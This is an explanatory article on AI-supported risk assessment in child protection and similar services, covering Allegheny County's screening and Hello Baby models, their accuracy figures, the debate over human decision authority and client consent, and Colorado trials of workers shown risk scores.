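# Human control, client notice and the right to decline in AI-supported risk assessment

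## What AI-supported risk assessment is and whom it concerns

A risk assessment is a judgement of how likely a stated harm is within a stated time, made to guide a decision. Child protection staff assess whether a parent will injure or neglect a child, clinicians assess whether a patient will attempt suicide, and courts assess whether a defendant will offend again. *The Digital Turn in Mental Health and Disability Law* (Gooding and Maker, 2024) describes how statisticians in Europe and North America began in the 1920s to formalise estimates of which parolees would return to crime. Public bodies now hold far more data on the people they deal with and have newer software to process it. Predictive models compute a score from linked records, and language models summarise a file or draft the assessment.

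The client is the person or family under assessment, whether they sought the service or an authority imposed it on them. The worker is the professional, such as a social worker, therapist or probation officer, who assesses the client or makes decisions about them. The agency employs the worker and runs the tool.

Most arguments about these tools concern who decides, what the agency tells the client, and whether the client can decline. A worker has human decision authority when he or she has the power, time and information to depart from the tool's suggestion. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence, can weaken that authority even when the rules stay the same. Notice is what the agency tells clients about the use of AI in their case. Under an opt-out arrangement, the agency uses AI unless the client declines; under an opt-in arrangement, it uses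 AI only if the client agrees first. A client who declines needs a human-only assessment, which the worker makes without the tool's score, summary or draft.

### From the call to the decision

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a predictive model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool at its child protection hotline since August 2016. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the tool supports one decision, whether to investigate a report.

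Suppose a teacher calls Allegheny County's child welfare hotline because a nine-year-old has missed weeks of school and comes in hungry. The county has discretion over reports of truancy and neglect. According to the *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), hotline staff may send such a report on for investigation ("screen it in") or close it without further assessment ("screen it out"). The call screener takes down the allegation, checks the details with the teacher and against official data, adds anyone else who lives in the household, and matches the names against the county's data warehouse, which links the records of several public services. After these steps, the screener runs the tool, which returns a score from 1 to 20. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the score comes from a model that developers built from nearly 77,000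 earlier reports to estimate the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years.

What the screener sees next depends on the score and the children's ages. Under the procedure the department described in April 2024, if the score is 18 to 20 and at least one child in the household is under 16, the screener sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of the number, and the software presets the decision to investigate. If the score is 1 to 12 and no child is under seven, the screener sees "low-risk protocol" and the software presets the decision to close. In all other cases, the screener sees the number and no default. So if the nine-year-old is an only child and the household scores 11, the software presets the decision to close. If there is also a two-year-old brother, the same score produces no default.

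The screener then consults a supervisor. PA 211's *Allegheny County Office of Children, Youth, and Families* tells callers that the supervisor reviews the available data on the family, assesses risk and safety, and makes the decision, and that a caseworker sets out within two hours if the child is unsafe. Supervisors can reverse the preset decision, and the department reports that they regularly do. A decision that departs from the tool's recommendation in this way is called an override. If the preset decision took effect without meaningful human involvement, it would be a solely automated decision.

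Investigators and later caseworkers never see the score, so it informs only the hotline's screening decision. Decisions to open a case or seek removal rest on what people find in the home. The screening decision still matters a good deal, because a family that the hotline screens out does not reach those later decisions on that report.

A health service typically generates a suicide-risk flag in a health record without any call, by running a model over the records of patients it already treats. The flag goes to a clinician who may know the patient well and may respond with a conversation or a safety plan. A reoffending score goes to a judge or parole board, and the person's liberty is at stake. Gooding and Maker give the example of COMPAS, which judges in some US jurisdictions use, and note that many instruments in this field rely on facts the person can no longer change, such as age at first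 offence.

### Scores and summaries

The hotline tool, the suicide flag and the reoffending score are all models that score records. Such a model takes coded fields, such as the number of earlier reports or the mother's age, weights them, and returns a risk score, which is a number or a band. The same fields always yield the same score. Because the score predicts a specific event, an agency can later count how often that event happened.

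A language model takes in text and produces text. *Documentation Strategies* (Reamer, 2025), a guide for social workers, treats generative AI, which creates new content, separately from predictive analytics, which might forecast that a client will relapse or that a parent will abuse a child. Agencies have adopted text tools largely to save time on case files. *Department of Family Services Uses AI to Build Human Connections* (2026), from Fairfax County, Virginia, describes a program that turns case content into structured reports. Clients must consent, and staff review the drafts for accuracy. After a pilot, the county extended the program to 150 more staff. Washington County, also in the US, adopted a platform that summarizes case notes, medications and previous services. Its vendor told StateScoop that the underlying model was trained on about 120 million case notes.

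A summary of this kind may contain no number, but it still affects the risk assessment, because a worker who reads two pages instead of three hundred judges the risk from what those two pages include. If the summary omits a note that a grandmother offered to take the child, or presents an allegation as fact, nothing on the screen marks the error. Language models can also produce different summaries of the same file on different runs, and can add things that the file does not contain. Somebody has to compare the summary with the full file to find such mistakes, which is the work the tool was meant to save. An agency could also ask a language model directly for a risk rating. The rating would look like a risk score, but nobody would know how often such ratings were right until someone had checked them against outcomes.

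### How accurate is a good model?

That check exists for a scoring model, and Allegheny County offers an unusually clear case. Hello Baby, the county's voluntary support programme for families with newborns, has its own model, separate from the hotline tool. The model uses county records to estimate the risk that a child will be removed from home by the third birthday, and the county offers its most intensive help to the families with the highest scores. Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2025) published the validation in *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services*. They built the model, and two of them disclose continuing funding for work with the county, but the design of the test was sound. They took 52,520 births from 2012 to 2015, trained the model on 39,365 of them and held back 13,155 for testing, keeping siblings together so that no family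 appeared in both groups. All these children were born years before Hello Baby began, so the programme could not have affected the outcomes.

To turn scores into action an agency needs a threshold, the score above which it flags a case or treats it differently. The paper puts it at the top 5% of births. Applied to the test births, its percentages give roughly these counts:

| | Removed by age three | Not removed | Total |
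|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (top 5%) | 131 | 527 | 658 |
| Not flagged | 112 | 12,385 | 12,497 |
| Total | 243 | 12,912 | 13,155 |

Precision is the share of flagged people to whom the predicted event happens. The model flagged 658 children and the event happened to 131 of them, so its precision was 19.9%. Among all people to whom the event happens, recall is the share that the model had flagged. The event happened to 243 children in total, so recall was 131 of 243, or 54%, and the model missed the other 112.

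The paper's abstract swaps recall and precision. It gives recall as 19.93% and precision as 54.10%, and the labels in the accuracy table have the same mistake, but the running text of the results correctly gives recall as 54.10% and precision as 19.93%. The abstract's figures can't be right: if 54.10% of the 658 flagged births had ended in removal, that would be 356 children, and if those 356 were only 19.93% of all removals, there would have been nearly 1,800 removals, or about 14 per hundred births. The rate in the county's data was 1.8 per hundred. An agency that relied on the abstract would tell its workers that most flagged families go on to have a child removed, when four in five do not.

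The county's explanation for parents has the two measures in the right order, but its accuracy figure could mislead them. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Hello Baby Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) put the model's accuracy at 92 percent, "if measured by AUC". AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen child who was later removed above a randomly chosen child who was not. Hello Baby's model ranks children very well by this measure. But a parent who hears "92 percent" will probably take it as the chance that a flag is correct, which is 20 percent (the same document describes this as "around 1 in 4"). Plain accuracy, the share of all births that the model classifies correctly, would also mislead, because a rule that flagged nobody would be right about 98 percent of these births and would find none of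 the 243 children.

The threshold is also a choice rather than a mathematical result. The county's document explains that agencies often set it to match the number of people a programme can serve. At first, only families who scored 20, the top 5%, qualified for the most intensive tier of Hello Baby. Lysy's *Hello Baby*, which retells a federal evaluation, reports that the county later added families who scored 19 after finding that they resembled those who scored 20. This would double the number of qualifying births in the test group to about 1,316. Such a change cannot lower recall, but here it must lower precision. Even if the added families had included all 112 missed children, precision would have dropped to 18.5%.

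### What the score leaves open

The model predicts removal, which Vaithianathan and colleagues call a proxy for abuse and neglect that typically go unobserved. They chose it partly because it requires a court and so is more than an allegation, but it is still a decision by officials. Some of the 527 flagged children who stayed at home may have suffered harm that no one noticed, and some of the 131 who were removed might have stayed at home under a different judge. If officials removed children from one group of families more readily than the evidence warranted, a model trained on their decisions would learn that pattern too. The researchers therefore checked the scores against rarer and more direct measures of harm. Across all 52,520 births, children with scores in the top 5% were 5.5 times as likely as the rest to die or nearly die from violence, accident or maltreatment (95% confidence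 interval 3.4 to 9.0). Selecting 5% of births by poverty or by the mother's youth gave ratios of only about 3. The score therefore does carry information about danger to children, although it estimates the probability of removal.

Public descriptions can easily obscure this distinction. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the hotline tool's score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", whereas the technical account gives the predicted outcome as court-ordered removal.

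Even if the proxy were perfect, the agency would still have to choose what to do about the 658 families. Let B be the benefit of acting on a family that would otherwise lose its child, and C the harm and expense of acting on a family that would not. Acting on the whole group is worthwhile only if 131 × B is greater than 527 × C, which means that B must be at least about four times C. For an offer of nappies, housing help and a support worker, which the family can turn down, C is mostly money and staff time. The developers think such errors are unlikely to harm families, though they use up places that others need. For a compulsory investigation of every flagged home, C includes having an official come to the door and ask about the children because of a birth record and some old files, and this would happen to 527 families. Removing children on the score alone would be indefensible, even though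 the same score, with the same accuracy, supports offering help.

B also depends on whether the help works, which accuracy figures cannot measure. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Fiscal Year 2026-27 Needs-Based Plan & Budget* (2025) reports that Hello Baby enrolled 1,830 high-risk families in the 2024-25 fiscal year, and that an independent evaluation found fewer investigations and substantiated cases among families with babies than before the launch. This before-and-after comparison is encouraging, but the county made other changes in those years. In 2023, for instance, it began offering services to families during an investigation without first opening a case.

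The 19.9% figure is a rate for a group. Gooding and Maker, drawing on the legal scholar Bernadette McSherry, point out that an assessor cannot tell where within a risk group a particular person lies. Hello Baby's model runs once, shortly after the birth, and runs again only if the family has another child in the county. The score therefore stays the same whether a worker who visits three months later finds that the mother has finished treatment and her sister has moved in, or that a violent former partner is back.

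### Voluntary and involuntary clients

An involuntary client is one who faces a legal or practical penalty for refusing the service. Parents under investigation are involuntary clients, as are people on probation who must attend assessments or risk going back to court. Someone who seeks out a therapist is usually a voluntary client. A parent whom Hello Baby contacts is also a voluntary client, because the family can refuse the services, leave at any time, and opt out of the scoring beforehand. The family in the hotline example, by contrast, did not make the call, and the tool may score them before anyone from the agency has spoken to them.

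A parent offered Hello Baby may already be a child welfare client. The county expected about 40% of the families eligible for the program's most intensive tier to be active with child welfare when the baby was born. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Child Welfare Status and Hello Baby Involvement* (2020) gives these parents the same right as anyone else to refuse the eligibility scoring and the services, and promises that refusing will not affect their child welfare case. A mother in that position has to believe that one part of the department will disregard the answer she gives another. Accepting also carries some risk. Asked whether engaging with Hello Baby's providers makes a report to child protection more likely, the county begins its answer to parents with "Possibly". Professionals who work with families must report maltreatment they observe.

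## Why the decision should stay with a person, and the case against

In Allegheny County, a hotline supervisor can reverse the software's preset decision, and many writers on social work think that somebody must always have this power. In *Human services organizations and the responsible integration of AI*, Perron, Goldkind and colleagues (2025) want people to remain the ethical agents in every practice decision. They would not let software settle a child's placement, a claim for benefits or a diagnosis without meaningful human oversight. Four arguments support this position. Some are reasons for a person to make the decision, while others are only reasons for a person to be able to correct it.

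### Facts missing from the records

A worker who visits a family may learn of changes that its Hello Baby score does not reflect. The argument for letting that worker depart from the score runs as follows:

1. Some facts that bear on the risk never reach the data, or reach them late.
2. Workers can learn these facts by talking to families, neighbours and teachers.
3. When workers act on what they learn, they improve decisions more than they spoil them.
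4. So agencies will decide better if workers can override the score.

Nobody seriously disputes that workers can learn relevant facts that a formula leaves out. The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* made the best-known case for formulas, accepted this. In his example, a formula may predict that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction.

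People who can override a tool may catch real exceptions, but they may also see exceptions that aren't there, so the dispute is over how they use this freedom. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) accepts that a judge may need to override a tool when the data contain errors or the case is unusual, but it also reports that simple decision trees with a few cues accurately reproduce judges' bail decisions. Judges may consider almost anything about a defendant, but most of it apparently makes little difference to what they decide. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed research on people who work with algorithmic advice and concluded that they usually depart from it in the wrong cases. He notes an exception from Allegheny County, where *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff overrode many mistaken scores.

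The worse it is to miss a family that needs help, the better a worker's evidence must be before dismissing a warning. Suppose a worker reviews the cases of the 658 children whom Hello Baby's model flagged, 131 of whom courts later removed, and clears 200. With no useful knowledge beyond the score, the worker would clear about 40 of the 131 and 160 of the others. If failing to help a family that needed it is ten times as bad as bothering a family that did not, those overrides would do 400 units of harm and prevent 160. They would do more good than harm only if the 200 included no more than 18 of the 131. At a ratio of four to one, the break-even point is 40, about what chance would give, so almost any real knowledge would help.

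### Prediction is only part of the decision

Suppose family A has a 30% chance of having a child removed within two years, and a support programme would lower it to 28%. Family B's chance is 15%, and the same programme would lower it to 5%. A model that predicts removal ranks family A higher, but the programme would lower family B's risk by five times as many percentage points.

A decision to intervene depends on how likely the outcome is, how much the intervention would change it, and whether that change justifies what the family goes through. The score estimates only the first, so defenders of human decisions conclude that a person has to judge the other two.

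Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, rejects any general right to have a person decide, but he accepts much of this argument. He writes that machine-learning tools mostly find correlations, so they are poorly suited to questions of cause, and he saw no prospect of their making ethical decisions well. He expected that research on causal inference might overcome the causal limit within a decade. He was writing before today's language models, which can read a whole case file and discuss a family's competing interests in plain prose. How well they do this needs testing, but an argument based on what machines cannot do at all is now much weaker.

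Workers also have no special access to cause and effect. A caseworker sees what happened to the families she visited, but not what would have happened if she had stayed away. An agency can learn that only by comparing similar families, preferably in a trial, and a model could use the results as well as a person could.

The point about values is stronger, although people at an agency settle some value questions once, for all cases, when they set a threshold. Green thinks this is inadequate when a decision requires weighing vague and conflicting aims in cases that are hard to classify beforehand. Investigating the report about the hungry nine-year-old who misses school, for example, might protect the child, or it might frighten the mother away from the school and the clinic that were helping.

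Green considers both how much discretion a decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. To be trustworthy, a tool must be transparent and tested for accuracy and fairness, with stronger proof required when the stakes are higher. If a decision needs little discretion and the tool is trustworthy, he would let software make it mostly or entirely. If it needs a lot of discretion and the tool is untrustworthy, people should decide without the tool. In mixed cases, people should mainly decide, using the tool only to the extent that rigorous research shows a benefit. Software could then apply an income test for benefits automatically, which Perron and colleagues would not allow. Green's position is stronger where the law sets the limit and the income figures are correct, because comparing two numbers requires no discretion.

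### Reasons and blame

An agency that sends an investigator to someone's door owes that person an explanation and must answer for the visit if it was wrong. A model cannot apologise or lose a licence, so a person must make the decision and take responsibility for it. Kerr (2023), in *In defence of human intelligence (and fallibility) in social work*, adds that social workers' judgement draws on empathy, and that they must be accountable because the same human qualities make their judgement fallible. He warns British colleagues that blaming the software will not impress the regulator or the courts.

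Huq replies that public bodies often act without giving reasons. He also argues that a model does rest on reasons, which its designers supplied when they chose the outcome, the data and the variables. That is true, but it would not satisfy many clients. The designers can explain why earlier reports raise a score, but a mother may want to know why those reports count against her when they all came from her former husband and investigators dismissed every one. Someone has to look at her case to answer that. The demand for reasons still supports human review more clearly than a human decision, because the reviewer need not be the person who made the decision and could look at the case after the software has produced a result.

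Answering for a decision also makes little sense without control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) introduced the term for people who are blamed when a system they barely controlled fails. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology by shifting blame to the operator. One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had jammed open and was draining the cooling water. The control room had no direct gauge for a crucial water level, and the operators shut off the emergency pumps because they believed there was too much water. Newspapers blamed human error, but it later emerged that managers had ignored recurring filter problems and cut corners on valve testing.

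Elish's cases come from power stations, aircraft and cars, but Green describes something similar in public administration. Detroit police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A call screener who is shown the words "high-risk protocol" without any reasons, and has other calls waiting, is in a poor position to take responsibility for what happens next. Kerr expects the pressure to grow because he thinks employers will fill any time that AI saves with more assessments, leaving workers less time to check its drafts.

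### Judgement as an individual

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, ran three experiments on how people perceive algorithmic decisions and found that participants worried about arbitrariness, generalisation and indignity. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, sets out the worry about generalisation as a philosophical argument. He describes individual justice as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. A statistical model can only generalise from earlier cases, so an agency that owes its clients individual justice cannot deliver it through a model. Binns argues that only human judgement can deliver it. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, similarly contrasts knowledge of a population with the law's traditional attention to the particular person.

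The weak point is the assumption that people judge without generalising. A social worker who worries about a bruise on a baby too young to crawl is right to rely on what such bruises have meant in other babies. Huq argues that even good judgement often depends on sound generalisations. He adds that a designer can give a model evidence about the individual, while a human official may rely on group statistics.

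A person can ask whether a case really resembles the others. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue in *Proceed with Caution* that, under structural injustice, an algorithm used alone has too crude a model of which cases are relevantly similar. Five earlier reports about a mother in a heavily policed housing block may be weaker evidence than five about a mother whom nobody was watching. A worker can draw that distinction, but one who shares the prejudice behind the reports may not, so the argument supports leaving the decision to a careful assessor more than to just any person.

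Huq discusses a narrower version that is harder to dismiss. Suppose a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes on those odds that the screen is blue now, while a friend walking past believes it because the screen looks blue to her. If the screen was not blue, the friend's mistake needs explaining in a way the owner's does not, because what she saw should have depended on the screen's actual colour. Huq sees no objection to using statistical evidence for predictions. He grants that it works differently when an official has to decide who is responsible for a past act, though he doubts that this gives the individual grounds for complaint. The difference matters a good deal in child protection, because a risk score would be the same whether or not a father hit his son last Tuesday, and so should not count as evidence that he did.

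### The case for the formula

In 1943 the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared two ways of predicting the first-term marks of 162 American college students. One was a formula that combined the student's school rank with an aptitude test score. The other was the judgement of counsellors, who also had much more information, including interviews and personality tests. The formula was slightly more accurate. The counsellors had given school rank and the test score too much weight and had made no systematic use of the other information.

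Many such comparisons followed Meehl's book. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical prediction, which combines data by a fixed rule, was about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians. It did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, so in most studies it had no substantial lead. Even when the two are equally accurate, the formula has the advantage of costing less and always giving the same answer to the same facts.

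Huq cites an estimate that replacing judges' predictions with a model's at domestic violence arraignments would cut the share of released defendants who reoffend from 20% to 10%. He also cites studies in which probation officers' overrides made a risk tool less accurate. Judges' discretion may have had a similar effect in sentencing. After the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply, and some studies found wider racial disparities. Huq concedes that a disparity does not by itself prove an error, but he doubts that judges used their new freedom to fit sentences to offenders.

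The hardest case for Huq is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. A conscientious official investigated and found the mistake, which seems to support a right to human review. Huq answers that a right of appeal would also attract people whom the system had classified correctly, that wealthier and better-informed people would use it most, and that reviewers would let some undeserving claims through. He would prefer to correct the data and audit the whole system, and he suggests a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human one. He thinks this could serve dignity better, since some people would rather deal with a machine than have a powerful stranger examine their failings.

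Huq is right that an agency should count all its errors, including those its reviewers introduce. His comparison with criminal trials is less convincing. He points out that the standard of reasonable doubt shows that society tolerates some wrongful convictions. But a defendant gets a hearing before the conviction and usually an appeal after it, so tolerating the errors that remain doesn't justify withholding the hearing.

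The accuracy studies mostly compare how well a formula and an expert make the same prediction, so they cannot show which is better at deciding how to act on it. Where the recorded outcome is itself an official decision, such as court-ordered removal, a model can predict judges' decisions better than any worker without being better at recognising danger to a child.

### When oversight is a pretence

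Green accepts much of the evidence against human overrides but does not conclude that software should decide. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and tool manuals that prescribe human oversight. Some restrict solely automated decisions, a restriction an agency can avoid by having someone click "approve". Others preserve the worker's discretion, or require "meaningful" oversight without defining it. All of them assume people can catch a model's mistakes. Yet an agency typically adopts a model because it predicts better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to check it. He finds a similar circularity in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Loomis* ruling, which let judges consult a risk score as long as it did not determine the sentence.

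Green argues that human oversight policies can do harm because they make a poor tool look safe. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity of the algorithm it used to sort job seekers, but called the result only a "second opinion" when critics objected. The promise of oversight lets an agency take credit for the tool's successes and blame staff for its failures.

This leads to the view that an agency should first establish whether the tool is fit for use. If the tool predicts better than workers do, and its errors fall at least as fairly, workers should not second-guess its predictions. If it predicts worse, the agency should not use it, because workers cannot tell which of its scores to distrust. But a tool and a worker may make mistakes in different cases, and then the two together could predict better than either alone. Even so, the common excuse that workers will use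 their judgement does not justify using a tool the agency knows to be unreliable.

A worker also cannot fix a tool that counts the wrong things. The Opioid Risk Tool, a questionnaire from 2005, was meant to identify pain patients who needed closer observation. It scores a family history of substance abuse and, for women only, sexual abuse before adolescence. Some clinicians have used it to refuse or withdraw treatment. A doctor who gives the score a little less weight still penalizes a woman for what someone else did to her. Some legal philosophers would base predictions about a person's conduct only on that person's own past choices. This demand is compelling for prison sentences but fits child protection less well, because the aim there is to protect someone else. A violent partner in the house matters even if the mother did not choose the violence.

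Green would move the main safeguard from the individual worker to the institution. Before using an algorithm in a high-stakes decision, an agency would have to justify it in writing and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not start using the algorithm without approval. This puts the burden on the people who choose the tool, but Green does not claim that it makes workers better at spotting errors.

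Aislinn Conrad, a University of Iowa researcher who once investigated child abuse reports in rural Kansas, would also give the people being assessed a role. Iowa Now's *Using AI in violence prevention should put survivors first, researcher argues* (2026) describes the framework she published in October 2026. Families and survivors of violence would have a say in how agencies use AI, and could find out why an algorithm had flagged them and contest the decision. Agencies would audit a system for bias before using it and regularly afterwards. They would use it to find housing, childcare and other help, not to increase surveillance. Conrad fears that data on public assistance or earlier contact with agencies will lead algorithms to flag poor families as dangerous when officials have only watched them more closely.

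Her framework is a set of recommendations and includes no trial to show how they would work. Its right to contest also faces the problem Huq raises, that the people best equipped to appeal are seldom those who most need to. An agency could address this by reviewing every adverse result itself, whether or not the client complains.

### Which decisions need a person

The case for a human decision is strongest when an agency has to establish what someone did or choose between aims that no rule has ranked. Deciding whether to remove a child usually involves both. Binns's argument would require a human decision wherever the agency owes the client individual justice, but it depends on a contested view of how people judge. The argument gives little reason to object to an automatic offer of help that a family can turn down.

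Accountability and the client's claim to an explanation both require review by a person who can change the result. For a benefits decision, the review can come afterwards because the agency can still pay what it owes, though a family short of rent may not be able to wait. A compulsory home visit or a night in foster care can't be undone, so the review has to come first, and a reviewer who examines the case properly is then more or less making the decision.

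The claims that workers know things missing from the data and that they can better judge what an intervention would change both depend on evidence about accuracy. An agency that allows overrides for these reasons should check in its own cases whether the overrides prevent more harm than they cause.

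## How workers decide when they are shown a risk score

A randomised trial, in which chance determines which families' scores workers can see, is the surest way to test whether workers decide better with a risk score. For *Better Together?* (2026), Grimon and Mills ran such a trial at the child protection service of a large Colorado county, then followed the children through the state's hospital records.

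### The Colorado trial

Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five workers met to review the hotline reports that had arrived since their last meeting. They sent about 30% for investigation and closed the rest, sometimes with an offer of voluntary help. From November 2020 to March 2022, software randomly assigned each household to one of two groups the first time it came up, and the household stayed in that group if someone reported it again. The team could open a risk score from 1 to 20 for households in one group, while the same screen showed no score for the others. The trial covered 4,681 children on 2,832 reports.

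The score came from a regression model that predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years. The chance of entering care ran from under 0.5% at a score of 1 to 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. The model drew mostly on the household's past dealings with child protection, which workers could look up, and its inputs did not include the new allegation. Teams read the allegation aloud, checked the score if they wanted to, and talked until everyone agreed. Managers encouraged workers to consult the score but did not require it. Teams recorded the score in their notes for at least 73% of the decisions where it was available, and some probably looked at it without recording it.

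Grimon and Mills counted six kinds of hospital visit that often go with maltreatment, including injuries, emergencies and exposure to drugs, starting 30 days after each child entered the trial. Children in the control group had 166 injury admissions per 1,000. Children whose workers could see the score had about 34 fewer per 1,000, or 21% less. An earlier version of the paper put the difference at 29%. The share of families investigated was the same in both groups, so if the score helped, it helped teams choose which homes to visit.

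Taken alone, the 21% fall narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068), and its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 71 fewer admissions per 1,000 to 3 more. An index that combines all six kinds of visit narrowly meets the threshold, with a fall of 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). But the researchers had registered only the six outcomes in advance, not this way of combining them, and a simpler count of visits gave p = 0.100. In the control group, 1.5% of children were in the top 1% of the index, which marks the worst hospital records, against 0.6% in the group with the score, a difference of about 20 children. This is the most striking result, but that analysis was not planned in advance either.

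Other details count in the trial's favour. All six outcomes moved in the right direction. For 11% of the children assigned to the score, workers tried to open it but found the tool temporarily unavailable, and those children fared much like the control group. Rhema Vaithianathan, who built the tool with colleagues, co-leads the research programme the trial belongs to, but the hospital data came from the state's hospital association, independently of both the developers and the workers. The score probably did some good, but the size of the benefit is far less certain than the headline suggests.

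### How a score can help without anyone obeying it

Teams were no more likely to investigate high-scoring children when they could see the score than when they could not. They had to weigh more than the score. Under state law, they must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child has no history, and they should not investigate a child with a long history if the new allegation does not amount to abuse or neglect. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had already had an investigation in the previous year, so another visit might have added little.

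Yet teams with the score seem to have chosen better which children to investigate. Investigators, who did not use the score, found injuries on about 6% of the children they visited in the control group and 11% in the group with the score. The children whom teams chose not to investigate also came to less harm afterwards when the team had the score, by 0.06 standard deviations, though this result is significant only at the 10% level.

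Grimon and Mills think the score spared teams the tedious work of piecing together years of old reports, so they could concentrate on how the new allegation fitted the family's history. The teams' notes give this some support. Teams with the score available were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody in their notes (p = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new" or "prior" (p = 0.039). The reduction in harm was also concentrated in harder cases, meaning those where the notes contained a question mark or a word like "unclear", where discussion lasted at least 15 minutes, or where the child had recently been in hospital.

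This explanation is plausible, but word counts are weak evidence for it. A team that has just looked at a score about the past may say "prior" more often without thinking any harder. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the information in the score from the effect of being reminded to think about history. Separating them would have required a third group of families, whose workers got the reminder but no score.

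### Fairness in the trial

The paper's abstract reports that hospitalisations fell "especially among disadvantaged groups", but the evidence for a larger effect in these groups is weak. Without the score, girls, Hispanic children and children from low-income families came to more harm than others. With it, the estimated gaps were 50% to 80% smaller, but none of these reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero. An earlier version reported a highly significant joint test. The researchers later found that a statistical command had mishandled their variables, and they disclose this in the current version.

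The results on who gets investigated are a little firmer. In the control group, teams investigated Black children with below-median scores far more often than other children with similar scores. When the score was available, the two rates were about the same. The drop is statistically significant, but the sample included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Across all risk levels, investigations of Black children fell by an estimated 13 percentage points, with a wide margin of error.

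### Would the score have done better alone?

The trial had no group of families for whom the score alone decided, because the law would not have allowed it. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened. They ranked the control group's children by score and supposed that the county had investigated the top 30%, the same share that workers chose. Every child then falls into one of four cells:

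| | Score would investigate | Score would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers investigated** | Harm as observed | Assume the child would have been no worse off without the visit |
| **Workers did not investigate** | Harm as observed, minus an assumed benefit R from a visit | Harm as observed |

Half the cells therefore hold data, and the other half hold assumptions. The assumption in the top right cell favors the algorithm as much as possible, since it supposes that every visit the algorithm would have skipped was useless. R is unknown, so the researchers tried a range of values. For any R below one standard deviation, workers with the score did slightly better than the score alone, though the difference was within statistical error. One standard deviation is already about twice the gap in harm between children who go into foster care and those who don't.

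The abstract's claim that workers and the algorithm together "would outperform" automation is too strong, because the comparison was a draw. But the draw was against an estimate that favored the algorithm, so it is still decent evidence for keeping the workers. A separate result depends only on which children have which scores, so it requires no guess about R. A rule that investigated the top 30% would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than the workers did.

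A milder policy would leave decisions to workers but require an investigation at the highest scores. The trial suggests this would have added little once teams could see the score. Among children who scored 20 and whom teams chose not to investigate, later harm was nearly 0.6 standard deviations above average in the control group, so workers without the score were missing some children in real danger. When teams could see the score, later harm in this group was only about 0.1 standard deviations above average (p = 0.070 for the difference), apparently because they had already picked out most of the children in danger.

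### What teams say when the number appears

Hospital records cannot show how workers discuss a case. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of 41 team meetings in Douglas County, also in Colorado, which had just introduced a very similar tool. The meetings covered 207 reports, and the teams that could open the score were randomly selected. Those teams looked up the family's history, read the new report, discussed it and came to a view before they opened the score.

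When a score matched the team's own view, workers said so and moved on, and nobody in the transcripts questioned it. Scores in the middle annoyed them. "That's a very neutral number for me," one worker said of a 12, and another called such scores useless because the team had to say yes or no. The screen also showed the percentage of children at each score who later left home, which could have helped with this problem, but the teams talked only about the number from 1 to 20.

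When an extreme score contradicted the workers' judgment, they explained it away. They said that the tool gave too much weight to old history or to particular factors such as alcohol, or that it did not account for the family's present situation. One team closed a report of neglect despite a score of 19, reasoning that the boy had food and soap and had eventually got home from school.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that a score changed. In one, a team planned to close a report of physical abuse in which a child's cuts might have been scratches. After seeing the score of 16, a worker pointed out that nobody had ruled out abuse and urged the others to reconsider. In the other, a team was going to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. The score was 20 and a worker said she was uncomfortable, so the team asked the colleagues on the open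 case to look into the new allegation too.

Some of the teams' objections were correct, such as the objection that the model had no access to the current allegation. Others were guesses. Workers had three hours of training, some admitted that they had not read the materials, and several expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, although the model did not use those records. A worker who discounts a score for a false reason still has authority over the decision but loses some of the information needed to make it well.

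This is the reverse of automation bias. The transcripts cannot show whether the teams were right to keep to their own judgment, because the study did not follow the children. The workers also knew that researchers were recording them, and the tool was new.

The transcripts seem to suggest that the score hardly matters, while the Colorado trial suggests that it does, but the two are easier to reconcile than they look. Eiermann and colleagues found no association between higher scores and more investigations (p = 0.72), which they took as confirmation that scores seldom changed minds. But Grimon and Mills also found no association in a county where children did better when workers had the score. The lack of an association is therefore consistent both with workers ignoring the score and with the score changing what they discuss.

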